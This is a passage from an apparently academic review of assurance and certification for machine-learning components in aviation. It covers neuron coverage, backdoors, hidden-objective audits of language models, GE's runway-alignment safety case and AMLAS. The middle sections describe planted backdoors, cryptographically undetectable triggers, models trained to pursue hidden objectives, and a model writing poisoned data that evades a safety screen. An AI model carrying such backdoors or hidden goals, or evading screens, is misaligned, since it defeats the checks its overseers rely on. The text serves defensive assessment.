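Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that a single test can achieve 100% structural coverage of a neural network. The same few lines of code run for every unit. If the programmer writes $\max(0, z)$ as "if $z > 0$", an input that makes $z$ positive for one unit and negative for another exercises both outcomes. The decision has only one condition, so this also satisfies MC/DC, and the single test meets Level A's coverage criteria.

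Tracing also loses much of its value with a learned model. With ordinary code, engineers trace requirements to code to check that nothing is missing, and code to requirements to check that nothing is extra. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, suggest that training data could count as detailed requirements. They want every requirement on the learned component to have matching requirements on the model, the data or both. An engineer could then trace "find the runway in rain" to a set of rainy images.

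This is a partial substitute because it works mainly in the first direction, and engineers still can't trace a weight back to a requirement. EASA's guidance also asks developers to record how they produced each version of a model, from the raw data to the final training run. These records help engineers find the cause of a known anomaly, but they don't reveal anomalies that nobody has noticed.

### Whether neuron coverage helps to find faults

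Researchers have tried to replace code coverage with measures of how much of the network a set of tests exercises. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test. If $T$ is the set of tests and $N$ the set of units, it is

$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{\big|\{\,n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \ \text{for some}\ x \in T\,\}\big|}{|N|}$$

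Neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a test set activates above a chosen threshold, distinguishes between test sets better than code coverage does. In three networks that read handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units. But the figure depends heavily on the threshold, and a high figure is useful for assurance only if test sets with higher coverage find more faults.

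In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether test suites with higher coverage, meaning they activate more of a network's units, cause more errors. They generated 2,095 suites, with more than 200,000 images, for eight networks that read digits, recognise objects or steer a car. They used two standard methods for making adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors, and modified both methods to activate more units. Coverage and errors had a strong positive correlation in 2 of 64 results and a negative correlation in 33. Suites with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images.

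Other experiments with adversarial examples support the same conclusion. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports a correlation of −0.54 between a coverage measure modelled on MC/DC and the share of adversarial images, across 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. Sets with more adversarial images therefore tended to have lower coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes earlier successes of coverage-guided testing mainly to the search for adversarial examples that accompanied it.

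Adversarial examples are a questionable way to evaluate coverage, though. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that a test set of only edge cases can reveal many faults while covering little of the network's normal behaviour. A weak correlation between coverage and adversarial errors therefore doesn't settle whether coverage is useful.

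*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) provides better evidence, because it counts distinct faults among ordinary images. The researchers grouped misclassified images into clusters and treated each cluster as one fault. To check this, they retrained two networks on most of the images in a cluster. Accuracy on the cluster's remaining images rose from zero to about two thirds, compared with under 30% on other clusters. They then drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes. In four of the networks they studied, neuron coverage had a statistically significant correlation with the number of faults in only 2 of 20 comparisons. A measure of how varied the images were, which doesn't use the tested network's internals, had higher correlations, between 0.25 and 0.39.

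Some results are more favourable to coverage. According to *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), tests that covered more of certain critical pathways through a network had higher failure rates. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirms that coverage-guided methods find fewer defects than adversarial ones, but adds that retraining on adversarial examples does not repair the defects that coverage-guided methods find. Coverage may therefore be worth using as one way to generate varied tests.

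Coverage is a poor guide to when testers can stop. Kim and colleagues examined a leading measure from 2023 that uses the variance of the units' outputs instead of a threshold. If two tests give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the measured coverage falls even though the tester has run more tests. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't tell how much testing remains.

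Full neuron coverage would still leave most combinations of units untested. In one of the collision-avoidance networks, 300 tests could activate every hidden unit but would cover only a tiny share of the roughly $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations that make proofs so difficult.

### Accidental and planted behaviour

Extra behaviour can arise by accident in training. A common form is the shortcut, where a network relies on something that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data. If most images of wet runways came from one airport, for example, a network might find runways in the rain partly by recognising that airport's hangars. A network may also produce odd outputs for inputs unlike any in its training data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has used "unintended behavior" to mean a model's output outside its ODD. That definition is too narrow for Innocuity, because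 the hangar shortcut operates inside the ODD.

An employee, a supplier of data or a company that trained the network under contract might also plant behaviour deliberately. Security researchers call a planted function a backdoor if a particular input, the trigger, activates it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, leaves cybersecurity out of scope. An applicant who does the same has covered only hidden functionality that arises by accident.

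Accidental faults and backdoors need different evidence. Accidental faults appear as often as the conditions that cause them, so tests on a representative sample can show roughly how rare they are. With a backdoor, an attacker decides when the trigger appears. Suppose the trigger is a painted pattern that would occur by chance in one landing in a trillion. After 30,000 landings without a failure, the applicant can correctly claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in ordinary use, but that rate no longer applies if an attacker paints the pattern beside a runway.

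### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors proves

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a dishonest trainer can sometimes plant a backdoor that no efficient method will detect. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for loan decisions. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing the application slightly.

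They have two main results, which differ in how much the inspector can see:

- If the inspector can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, the trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure, because the hidden mechanism responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature.
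- If the inspector also has the weights and the training data, the result covers two particular training methods, which build a model on randomly chosen features. The trainer uses the prescribed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, one of them related to lattice cryptography, are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

"Undetectable" here means that no algorithm with a feasible running time can distinguish altered models from honest ones noticeably better than by guessing. The second result doesn't extend to deep networks trained in the usual way, and neither result implies that every backdoor is undetectable. But together they rule out a general inspection method that could show that any given model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor. They also limit what an applicant can infer from robustness tests. Even if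 a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, a backdoored version could be indistinguishable from them to every efficient algorithm and still have an adversarial example close to every input.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider remedies that don't depend on detection. A customer could require proof that the trainer ran an agreed algorithm with genuinely random numbers, but this only works if the customer is buying computing power rather than expertise. Retraining the network briefly might disrupt a backdoor, but a signature-based one can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work if the customer knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input, but a trainer who knows what noise to expect can design the trigger to withstand it.

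Later work distinguishes between ways of planting a backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that an attacker who influences a model only through the labels on its training examples can't install a trigger rule that is impossibly hard for a defender to reconstruct. If training on $m$ labelled examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with $m$ similar examples can learn it by running the same training, but if the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's own training fails.

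Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. According to Kaneko, earlier constructions avoid this limit because the attacker controls the random numbers, writes to the weights directly or chooses the model's function outright.

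Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger rule from labelled examples. It doesn't show that a defender can detect a backdoor, and an assessor normally has no examples of triggers before a product enters service. The result would be more useful after an incident, when investigators have some triggers to study.

An applicant can avoid the situation in the theorem by training the network in-house and making sure no single person controls the random numbers. The assurance case then relies on claims about staff, suppliers and access to computers, which ordinary security audits can examine.

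### Audits for hidden objectives

Some of the best evidence on detection comes from blind tests on language models, where one group of researchers trains a model to behave badly in secret and others try to find out what is wrong. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. It also exploited flaws that it had only seen described in documents and had never been rewarded for exploiting.

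Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to the weights and training data all discovered it. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and because the fourth lacked both the weights and the data, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

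Later studies have automated the audits. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, built an AI agent that found the same model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and gave an agent different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that sent the model varied prompts, although tools for examining the model's internal activity sometimes helped. Its success also depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model.

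Auditors in these studies know, or have good reason to expect, that there is something to find. An assessor who finds nothing has to decide how much that is worth. Suppose the assessor starts by giving a model a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and the audit would find one 42% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.58}{0.10 \times 0.58 + 0.90} \approx 6\%$$

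The audit has reduced the doubt by less than half. The 42% figure also comes from a single model with one planted objective, so it may be quite wrong for another model.

Some of these techniques don't work on a runway detector, because nobody can question it in words. But it has far fewer kinds of output to examine, and its maker can give the assessor the weights and the data. An applicant who withholds them should expect little credit for a clean audit.

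### The premise that the training data are clean

An argument for Innocuity may include the premise that the training data contain nothing harmful, and cite screening as evidence. Two recent studies of language models weaken this inference. In an Anthropic stress test reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) told the company's model Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misbehave. Claude could practise against the screen, and with enough attempts it succeeded.

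In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that, in small models, harmful data that had little effect alone could create a hidden backdoor when certain clean data were added. Developers might have expected more clean data to weaken the effect.

Even if an applicant can show that every example passed the screen, the whole set may not be safe to train on, because its effect depends on how the examples combine. The premise therefore needs to be narrower, and could state that the data passed a named screen, that they came from identified sources and that nobody altered them afterwards. A separate claim, supported by tests of the trained model, has to cover what the model learned from the data. Whoever chooses the screen should also consider whether an attacker could have practised against it, because a screen that catches careless mistakes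 may not stop someone who can try repeatedly.

Neither study involved the small image or control networks that aviation is considering, so the effects may not be equally strong there. But an applicant whose argument relies on screening alone has no evidence that they are absent.

### Limiting the harm from behaviour nobody has found

Since Innocuity requires only that extra behaviour has no unacceptable impact, the applicant doesn't have to find all of it. The most direct alternative is to limit the effect any output can have. The FAA-sponsored runway alignment study uses a similar argument, based on failure conditions. If the drone's manoeuvre network can choose among only five manoeuvres, engineers can check whether the worst choice would be safe in each situation. Where it would be, the reason for the choice doesn't matter, so the argument covers both shortcuts and backdoors.

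Engineers can't always make the worst output safe without making the system useless. For example, limiting an avoidance manoeuvre so that it can't cause a collision may leave it too weak to prevent one. Limits on single outputs can also fail to prevent harm from a sequence of outputs, such as the repeated MCAS commands, and they cover only effects that the safety assessment has identified.

Filtering the inputs reduces the situations in which hidden behaviour can appear. A filter might reject images that are too dark or come from outside the approved area, and blur fine detail that could carry a trigger. Filtering does not stop a shortcut that operates on ordinary images, or a trigger that looks like a normal part of the scene. A strict filter also makes the system unavailable more often, and if the filter is a neural network, the applicant has to show that the filter has no hidden functionality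 either.

A run-time monitor can hand over to a simpler backup if the model's outputs break a rule. It can catch harmful behaviour whatever the cause, but only where engineers have what Goodloe calls an actionable specification. The monitor also needs information that the fault or the attacker hasn't affected. If it compares the camera-based runway position with satellite navigation, someone who can interfere with both the camera's view and the satellite signal may defeat it. The applicant also has to test the whole sequence to show that the monitor acts early enough for the backup to recover.

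The remaining option is dissimilar redundancy, in which engineers build two or more components in different ways and compare their outputs. Suppose two runway detectors each fail in one approach in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in one approach in a million. If the second fails in 5% of the cases where the first does, both fail in one approach in 20,000, which is fifty times as often.

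Independent failure is hard to achieve even in ordinary software. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million tests and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two networks trained on the same images may learn the same shortcut, and two that start from the same published model may inherit the same backdoor. An applicant who claims credit for dissimilarity should use different data, different suppliers and preferably different sensors, and should measure how often the components fail together. These measurements cover only accidental failures, because an attacker who knows both components can try to make them fail together.

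## Complete arguments assembled for neural networks

An applicant eventually has to combine the claims of Intent, Correctness and Innocuity into a single case for one system. Engineers from the GE companies tried this for a hypothetical system in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, which they wrote for the FAA. They assigned the system DAL A, the strictest assurance level, to test their arguments on a hard case, and they published enough detail for an outsider to check those arguments.

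### A system that steers along the runway

The system takes over after touchdown and keeps the aircraft on the centre line while it slows to a stop. GE suggests that such a system could help land an aircraft whose pilots are incapacitated, as on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. A pilot can override one version of the system, while the other operates without a pilot. The design has four parts:

- Three cameras look at the runway from the nose, the left wing and the right wing.
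- Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, which consists of an input filter and a trained network. The filter rejects images unlike the training data. From the rest, the network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, $d$, and the angle between the aircraft and the centre line, $\theta$.
- The flight management system takes the three pairs of estimates and decides how to correct the aircraft's path.
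- The autopilot carries out the correction.

The aircraft needs both numbers. If $\theta$ is zero, the aircraft is pointing along the runway but could still be rolling close to the edge.

GE chose this system from four candidates by scoring them against weighted criteria. The complexity of the AI and the chance of publishing the work each had a weight of 9, safety criticality 1, and the maturity of existing verification evidence 0. The study could therefore test the structure of the arguments but was unlikely to have much evidence to support them.

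### The network and its errors

GE used a public dataset from Stanford University and a network that other researchers had trained on it. The images come from the flight simulator X-Plane 11 and show the view from the right wing of a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan as it moves along one runway at Grant County International Airport. There are 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images, divided almost equally between morning, afternoon, overcast and night.

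The network's creators wanted to analyse it with the solver Marabou, so they made the images very small. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the picture to greyscale and divided it into 128 boxes. They replaced each box with the average of its 16 brightest pixels, which left an image of 8 by 16 pixels. If the 128 units in the network's first layer are these pixels, the network has 2,290 adjustable numbers, about a sixth as many as one of the collision-avoidance networks. A solver might well prove useful properties of such a small network, but GE reports no proofs.

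The researchers also trained separate networks on each lighting condition. The table gives the mean squared error on the test images, combined over both outputs.

| Test images | Trained on all four conditions | Trained on the same condition only | Trained on mornings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Overcast | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Night | 15.7 | 21.6 | 103.4 |

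The last column shows how badly a network can perform outside the conditions it was trained on. The error of the network trained on morning images is about 45 times as large at night as in the morning. GE chose the network trained on all four conditions, which does better at night than the one trained only on night images. The chosen network's error is still about five times as large at night as by day.

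These figures are hard to relate to safety. If $d$ is in metres and $\theta$ in degrees, as GE's definitions suggest, the combined figure adds squared metres to squared degrees. At night the typical error could be as much as 4 metres in position or 4 degrees in angle, since $\sqrt{15.7} \approx 4.0$, but we can't tell from the total how much comes from each. An average is also a poor guide to the rare large errors that could take an aircraft off the runway.

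### Failure conditions and requirements

GE's safety assessment lists six failure conditions at three levels, and rates all of them catastrophic.

| Level | Missing output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No lateral steering | Incorrect lateral steering |
| Perception subsystems together | No correction data from any of the three | Hazardously misleading correction data |
| Single network | The filter blocks unfamiliar images, for example after a change of sensor, so the network gives no answer | Noise, tilt or stretching that the training data lacked leads to a wrong answer |

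GE also treats a wrong answer to an ordinary image as a failure if it could contribute to one of the higher-level conditions. Engineers expect any trained network to make some of these mistakes, but classing them as normal behaviour would have left a cause of incorrect steering outside the assessment.

The requirements are short:

1. The perception subsystem must compute the angle between the aircraft's centre line and the runway's during approach and landing.
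2. The network must compute the same angle when it receives a filtered image.
3. The training data must include augmentation, meaning artificially altered examples, for all known variations that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions, apart from deliberate attacks.
4. The flight management system must announce that it cannot determine the lateral position if the correction parameters from all three inputs disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

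GE wrote the third requirement to deal with distorted images. The fourth deals with wrong answers that the perception subsystem can't recognise by itself, because it has no information beyond what the network learned in training.

### The premises and their evidence

GE used the Friendly Argument Notation to write one argument for each property. The arguments are templates for any component that consists of an input filter and a network trained by supervised learning. Engineers on a real project would adapt each premise to their system, break it into smaller premises where necessary, and supply the evidence. The table outlines the premises and compares them with the contents of the runway study.

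| Property | Premise | Material in the runway study |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements are correct, complete and verifiable | Four example requirements, with no record of a review |
| Intent | The development data suit the operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples | Simulator images in four kinds of light, with no reported check for bad samples |
| Intent | The network is not used outside its intended scope | An input filter in the design, but no method for building it |
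| Correctness | The training process and the qualification data are appropriate | A short account of the training, and a test set from the same simulator and runway |
| Correctness | The network meets its requirements, both as trained and on the aircraft's computer | Average errors for the trained network only |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component | Examples of failure conditions |
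| Innocuity | Requirements on the component or on the equipment that uses its output mitigate every identified failure condition | The augmentation and alarm requirements, with no evidence that anything meets them |

None of the premises has enough evidence to support a real application. GE acknowledges that rigorously validating the arguments will require answers to difficult questions. Several premises depend on methods that engineers still need for defining an unfamiliar image for the filter, quantifying a network's probability of failure, and testing whether a dataset represents complex conditions.

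The arguments also depend on work they do not cover. GE assumes that another team verifies the image processing and that the processing is identical in development, qualification and flight. The existing standards or separate Overarching Properties arguments would cover the flight management system and the other conventional parts.

### Gaps in the requirements

The requirements cover the angle $\theta$ but not the distance $d$. GE's formal encoding of the requirements, in an appendix, has the same omission. A network that got the angle right but always reported the aircraft as on the centre line would satisfy the first two requirements. A reviewer could find this gap by listing the system's outputs and checking that each has a requirement.

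The omission also affects Correctness and Innocuity. Because no requirement specifies $d$, the applicant can argue for Correctness without showing that $d$ is accurate. Under the definitions, $d$ is extra behaviour, so the applicant would have to show under Innocuity that it is harmless, even though the aircraft can't stay on the centre line without it.

The required angle has no tolerance either, so nobody can judge whether the network's night-time error is acceptable, even with more test images. The requirement also covers the approach, which GE's table of flight phases defines as ending when the landing flare begins. The aircraft is in the air until then, but the training images show the view from an aircraft moving along the runway, so either the requirement is too broad or the data are too narrow.

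The augmentation requirement specifies what goes into training but not how the trained network must behave. A network trained on thousands of tilted images can still misread the next one. The published training set varies the lighting, and GE describes no further augmentation, so there is no evidence that the data meet even this requirement. The GE report calls the requirement notional and leaves its quality out of scope. That is reasonable for a research example, but Intent depends on the quality of the requirements.

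### When the cameras agree on a wrong answer

The alarm is the main protection against wrong answers to ordinary images, but it goes off only when the networks disagree. If low sun on a wet runway causes the same error in all three networks, their estimates agree and the alarm does not go off. Three networks trained on similar images are likely to share some weaknesses. GE's data also come only from the right wing, so the study provides no evidence about how a network would perform with the other two cameras.

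The wording leaves several other cases unclear. Three estimates of a distance will almost never be identical, so the requirement needs to state how large a difference counts as disagreement. If two networks make the same mistake and the third is right, it isn't clear whether "all three" disagree. A flight management system that followed the majority would then steer by the wrong estimate.

The requirement doesn't give the length of a cycle either. Suppose the aircraft moves at 30 metres per second and a false reading makes it steer 2 degrees away from the centre line. If a cycle lasts one second, the aircraft travels 300 metres before the alarm and drifts about $300 \times \sin 2^\circ \approx 10$ metres sideways. With ten cycles a second, it drifts about 1 metre.

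In the version with a pilot, the pilot might take over steering in time after the alarm. In the version without one, the alarm alone only changes misleading data into missing data, which GE also rates as catastrophic, so the requirement needs to name a backup that can steer.

GE presents the three cameras as a simple example and says there are other ways to mitigate such failures. In its design, the flight management system also receives information from other sensors. A requirement to compare the cameras' estimates with an independent position measurement could catch some errors that all three cameras share.

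### Inferring harmlessness from a list of failures

The Innocuity argument avoids having to identify which parts of a network are unnecessary. Let $U$ be the set of behaviours of the component that could have an unacceptable impact, and $F$ the set of failure conditions that the safety assessment has identified. The argument has two premises:

$$U \subseteq F \quad\text{and}\quad \text{requirements mitigate every member of } F$$

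It follows that requirements mitigate every member of $U$. GE concludes that no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact.

The inference to mitigation is valid, but it depends on the first premise, because the second premise doesn't apply to any harmful behaviour missing from $F$. GE concedes in a footnote to its report that for non-deterministic systems in the real world, it is hard to prove mathematically that the assessment has identified every failure condition. The report's example doesn't satisfy the first premise, since GE says its list is not exhaustive.

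One way to repair the argument is to classify failures by output instead of cause. For any image, the network gives no answer, an answer within tolerance or an answer outside it. These three cases cover every possible output, and GE's broad definition of a network failure is already a step toward this classification. The second premise then becomes harder to support, because the requirements have to mitigate every wrong answer, whatever caused it. This includes cases where all three networks give the same wrong answer, which the present alarm would miss.

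In the second premise, "mitigated" can mean that a failure is less likely or does less harm, and GE doesn't quantify either. At DAL A, the applicant has to connect the mitigation to a limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. GE also considers Innocuity satisfied if suitable requirements exist for the flight management system. A separate part of the certification has to show that the system meets them, so the Innocuity argument alone doesn't establish that the alarm works.

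### The battery monitor

The GE team developed its first version of these arguments for a much less critical system. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, describe a backup battery that powers an aircraft's flight data recorder for ten minutes if the main supply fails. One network estimates the battery's remaining charge, and another estimates its health, which is its capacity relative to a new battery's. The monitor triggers a recharge when the charge falls to 30% and a maintenance request when the health falls to 70%. The worst failure condition is minor, so the system is DAL D.

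Its requirements are better than the runway system's in one respect. The maintenance requirement has a tolerance of plus or minus 1%, so a tester can tell whether the network has met it.

The 2023 arguments have eleven premises, four for Intent, five for Correctness and two for Innocuity. At DAL D, Paul and colleagues left out the premises that the development data contain no malicious inputs and that the developers trained the network on the intended data. They reasoned that training data resemble low-level requirements, which developers of ordinary DAL D software usually don't have to review or verify against the code. For the other nine premises, they proposed reviews and tests modelled on DO-178C and on the aviation guidelines for system development. They relied on DO-178C to decide how much evidence was enough, and said this dependence was something to improve.

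The weak point was the data, which came from four lithium-ion batteries that NASA had repeatedly charged and discharged in a laboratory. The health network was trained on three of the batteries, leaving only the fourth for testing on unseen data, while the charge network was trained on one, leaving three. Thousands of readings from one battery are not independent trials. Even if the health network had stayed within its tolerance throughout the test, a test on one battery would only rule out failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. For the charge network, the same result on three batteries would lower that limit to 63%.

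Citing later reports from the same project, Daw and Holloway conclude that the team fully showed only Innocuity for the health monitor. This is surprising because Innocuity depends on Correctness in the 2023 version, since requirements prevent harm only if the network or its safeguards meet them. The later argument may have been different. A simpler reason to accept that the monitor is harmless is that its worst failure has only a minor effect, but this reason doesn't apply to the runway system.

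Making the Innocuity argument changed the design. The team had to look for failures specific to the networks, and as a result it added requirements and safeguards so that the monitor would never rely on a network alone for inputs outside the range of its training data. Paul and colleagues admit that it may be impossible to guarantee that the qualification data adequately represent the operating conditions if those conditions vary continuously. Temperature and current vary continuously, as do most of the conditions an aircraft encounters.

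### Other networks in aviation

Other researchers have used the properties for networks with different kinds of evidence. Späth, Varchev and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, developed arguments for three publicly available aviation applications. They found some common elements, but the strategies differed with the technology and its use. Daw and Holloway summarise the cases:

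- A vision system guides an aircraft to the runway. The argument relies on the quality of the training data, measurements of performance and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. The case showed how much depends on careful selection of the data.
- A collision-avoidance network imitates a lookup table that engineers have already validated. The argument combines formal verification with a safety net that operates in flight.
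- An engine monitor combines machine learning with a physical model of the engine. The argument has to connect evidence about the model, including its reuse of knowledge learned in another setting, to the safety goals of the whole system.

In the collision-avoidance case, the table provides a reference answer, so engineers can specify much of what the network should do. They still have to show that the table is right and decide what the network should do between the table's entries. The vision system has no such reference. For the engine monitor, the applicant has to justify applying what the model learned elsewhere to this engine. A common template can prompt an applicant to address these points, but the three systems need different evidence.

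*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) examines a neural network that detects the peripheral devices connected to an aircraft's shared computers. The same approach could serve cabin lighting at DAL D or emergency lighting at DAL A. The paper assesses the system against both EASA's draft guidance for machine learning and the Overarching Properties, making it one of the few cases where the two can be compared on the same system.

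They complied with EASA's development process and met its key objectives, but many others didn't apply because EASA wrote them with human users in mind. When they used the Overarching Properties, they found several reasons to doubt the case. Daw and Holloway report that these included difficulty specifying the ODD and showing that the verification covered enough of it, which other approaches had left implicit. Luettig and colleagues list further open problems for machine learning in aviation, including how to validate requirements expressed as data, how much verification is enough, and how to mitigate unintended behaviour.

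The comparison suggests that an explicit argument can expose gaps that a list of objectives does not, but it covers only one system. The same people also recur in this literature. Daw worked on all four cases and co-wrote the review that summarises them. Holloway wrote the document that defines the properties and co-wrote both the review and the study of three applications. Independent teams would provide a stronger test, especially if they had to persuade an authority.

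### AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) as guidance in 2021. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is a journal article that presents it. AMLAS prescribes six stages of work alongside the development of a learned component and provides a pattern for each stage's part of the safety case.

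| Stage | Work | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Define the component's role, the system around it and its environment | Safety requirements for the component, whatever technology it uses |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into requirements that suit a trained model | Performance and robustness requirements, with results of their validation |
| 3. Data | Specify, generate and validate the data | Justified data requirements, a log of how the team generated the data, and separate sets for development, internal testing and verification |
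| 4. Learning | Train models on the data | A candidate model |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on inputs absent from the training data | Evidence on whether it meets the requirements from stage 2 |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the component into the system | Evidence on whether it still meets the system's safety requirements |

The patterns are Goal Structuring Notation diagrams with blanks for the developer to fill in. In stage 1, for example, the top claim is that a component satisfies its safety requirements in a defined environment. The developer names the component and links the claim to documents that describe the system, its surroundings and the requirements. The developer must also state the assumption that the wider safety process has correctly identified those requirements. A reviewer can therefore trace each claim to a particular product of the work and see the assumptions behind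 it. The stages are iterative, so if verification fails, the team may go back to change the requirements or collect more data.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. They start by asking how many signs per 1,000 miles a careful human driver might miss. They then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many camera frames will show each one and how far the car needs to brake. This analysis leads to three requirements for the detector:

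- It must find a stop sign on the planned route in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- The probability of reporting a sign that isn't there must be below 1% per frame.
- It must place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These numbers are safe only in combination with the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, a 1% rate allows one false stop sign detection every ten seconds on average, so the component that decides when to brake has to ignore isolated detections without ignoring real signs.

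In stage 2, the example replaces all three requirements with a score called mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. For one type of sign, the score is roughly the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. A detector that makes no false reports but can find at most 90% of the signs scores 0.90 and passes, although the original requirement was 95%.

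Paterson and colleagues say that the developer must show that the chosen score guarantees all three original requirements, so the validation step in stage 2 should catch this mistake. The written argument is useful here because a developer who followed the stages without having to justify the translation could miss the mistake.

The developer must also show that the detector reaches the required score across a range of conditions. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes $4^3 \times 3^3 = 1{,}728$ combinations, so the developer has to explain in the safety case how the team chose which ones to test and why it left out other conditions, such as snow.

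### AMLAS and the Overarching Properties

Delseny and colleagues considered the Overarching Properties too abstract to be a complete means of compliance and thought that engineers would have to refine them for machine learning. GE's templates refine them by stating what an applicant must show, but let the applicant decide how to show it. AMLAS also prescribes the stages and their products, so it leaves developers less freedom than the Overarching Properties but more than DO-178C. The developer still chooses the thresholds, operating conditions and tests, and must justify each choice.

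That extra prescription would have helped with the runway system. AMLAS calls for at least one performance requirement and one robustness requirement, so the engineers would have had to decide how large an error in angle was safe, and a tester could have judged the results at night against that limit. The engineers would probably also have noticed the missing requirement for $d$ when they worked out what the network must get right to prevent incorrect steering. But AMLAS couldn't guarantee that they would notice it, because it starts from safety requirements that are assumed to be correct.

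AMLAS covers only requirements that affect safety, whereas Intent covers everything the stakeholders need. Most of the work in AMLAS's stages 1 to 3 could support Intent, and most of that in stages 3 to 6 could support Correctness, but no stage is devoted to Innocuity. Suppose a certain sticker makes the detector ignore a stop sign. If such stickers are rare, the detector can still find signs in 95% of frames and pass. The Innocuity claim at least requires the applicant to explain why such behaviour would be harmless, although GE's version would not cover the sticker unless someone had put it on the list of failures.

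Paterson and colleagues report that teams have applied AMLAS in healthcare, road vehicles and aerospace, and that it has informed guidance in several industries. They designed it mainly for models trained on labelled examples before deployment, and large language models are outside their main focus.

An applicant could combine the two. The products of the AMLAS stages could serve as evidence for GE's Intent and Correctness premises, which currently have little. Innocuity would need a separate argument about the worst effects the outputs can have. For the runway system, that argument would require steering limits and a position check, both independent of the three networks.

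## How an assurance case is challenged and how much confidence it earns

Reviewers test an assurance case by looking for defeaters, or reasons to doubt it. If they find none, the case may be sound, or they may not have looked hard enough. An assessor therefore has to judge how thorough the search was as well as how good the argument is.

### Three kinds of defeater

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust a piece of evidence. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning that means the conclusion could be false even if all the premises were true.

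Suppose the invented airline's runway camera has completed 30,000 test landings without a failure. This result supports a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 landings only if the test set is representative of real operation. The applicant argues that it is, because the mix of conditions in the test set matches the mix in the airline's landing records.

| Kind | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim that the test set represents operation | Only 1% of the test landings were on snow, but 4% of landings in service are |
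| Undermining | The landing records | Crews often logged thin snow as "wet" |
| Undercutting | The step from "the listed conditions match" to "the test set represents operation" | Conditions that nobody listed may differ |

### From doubt to residual doubt

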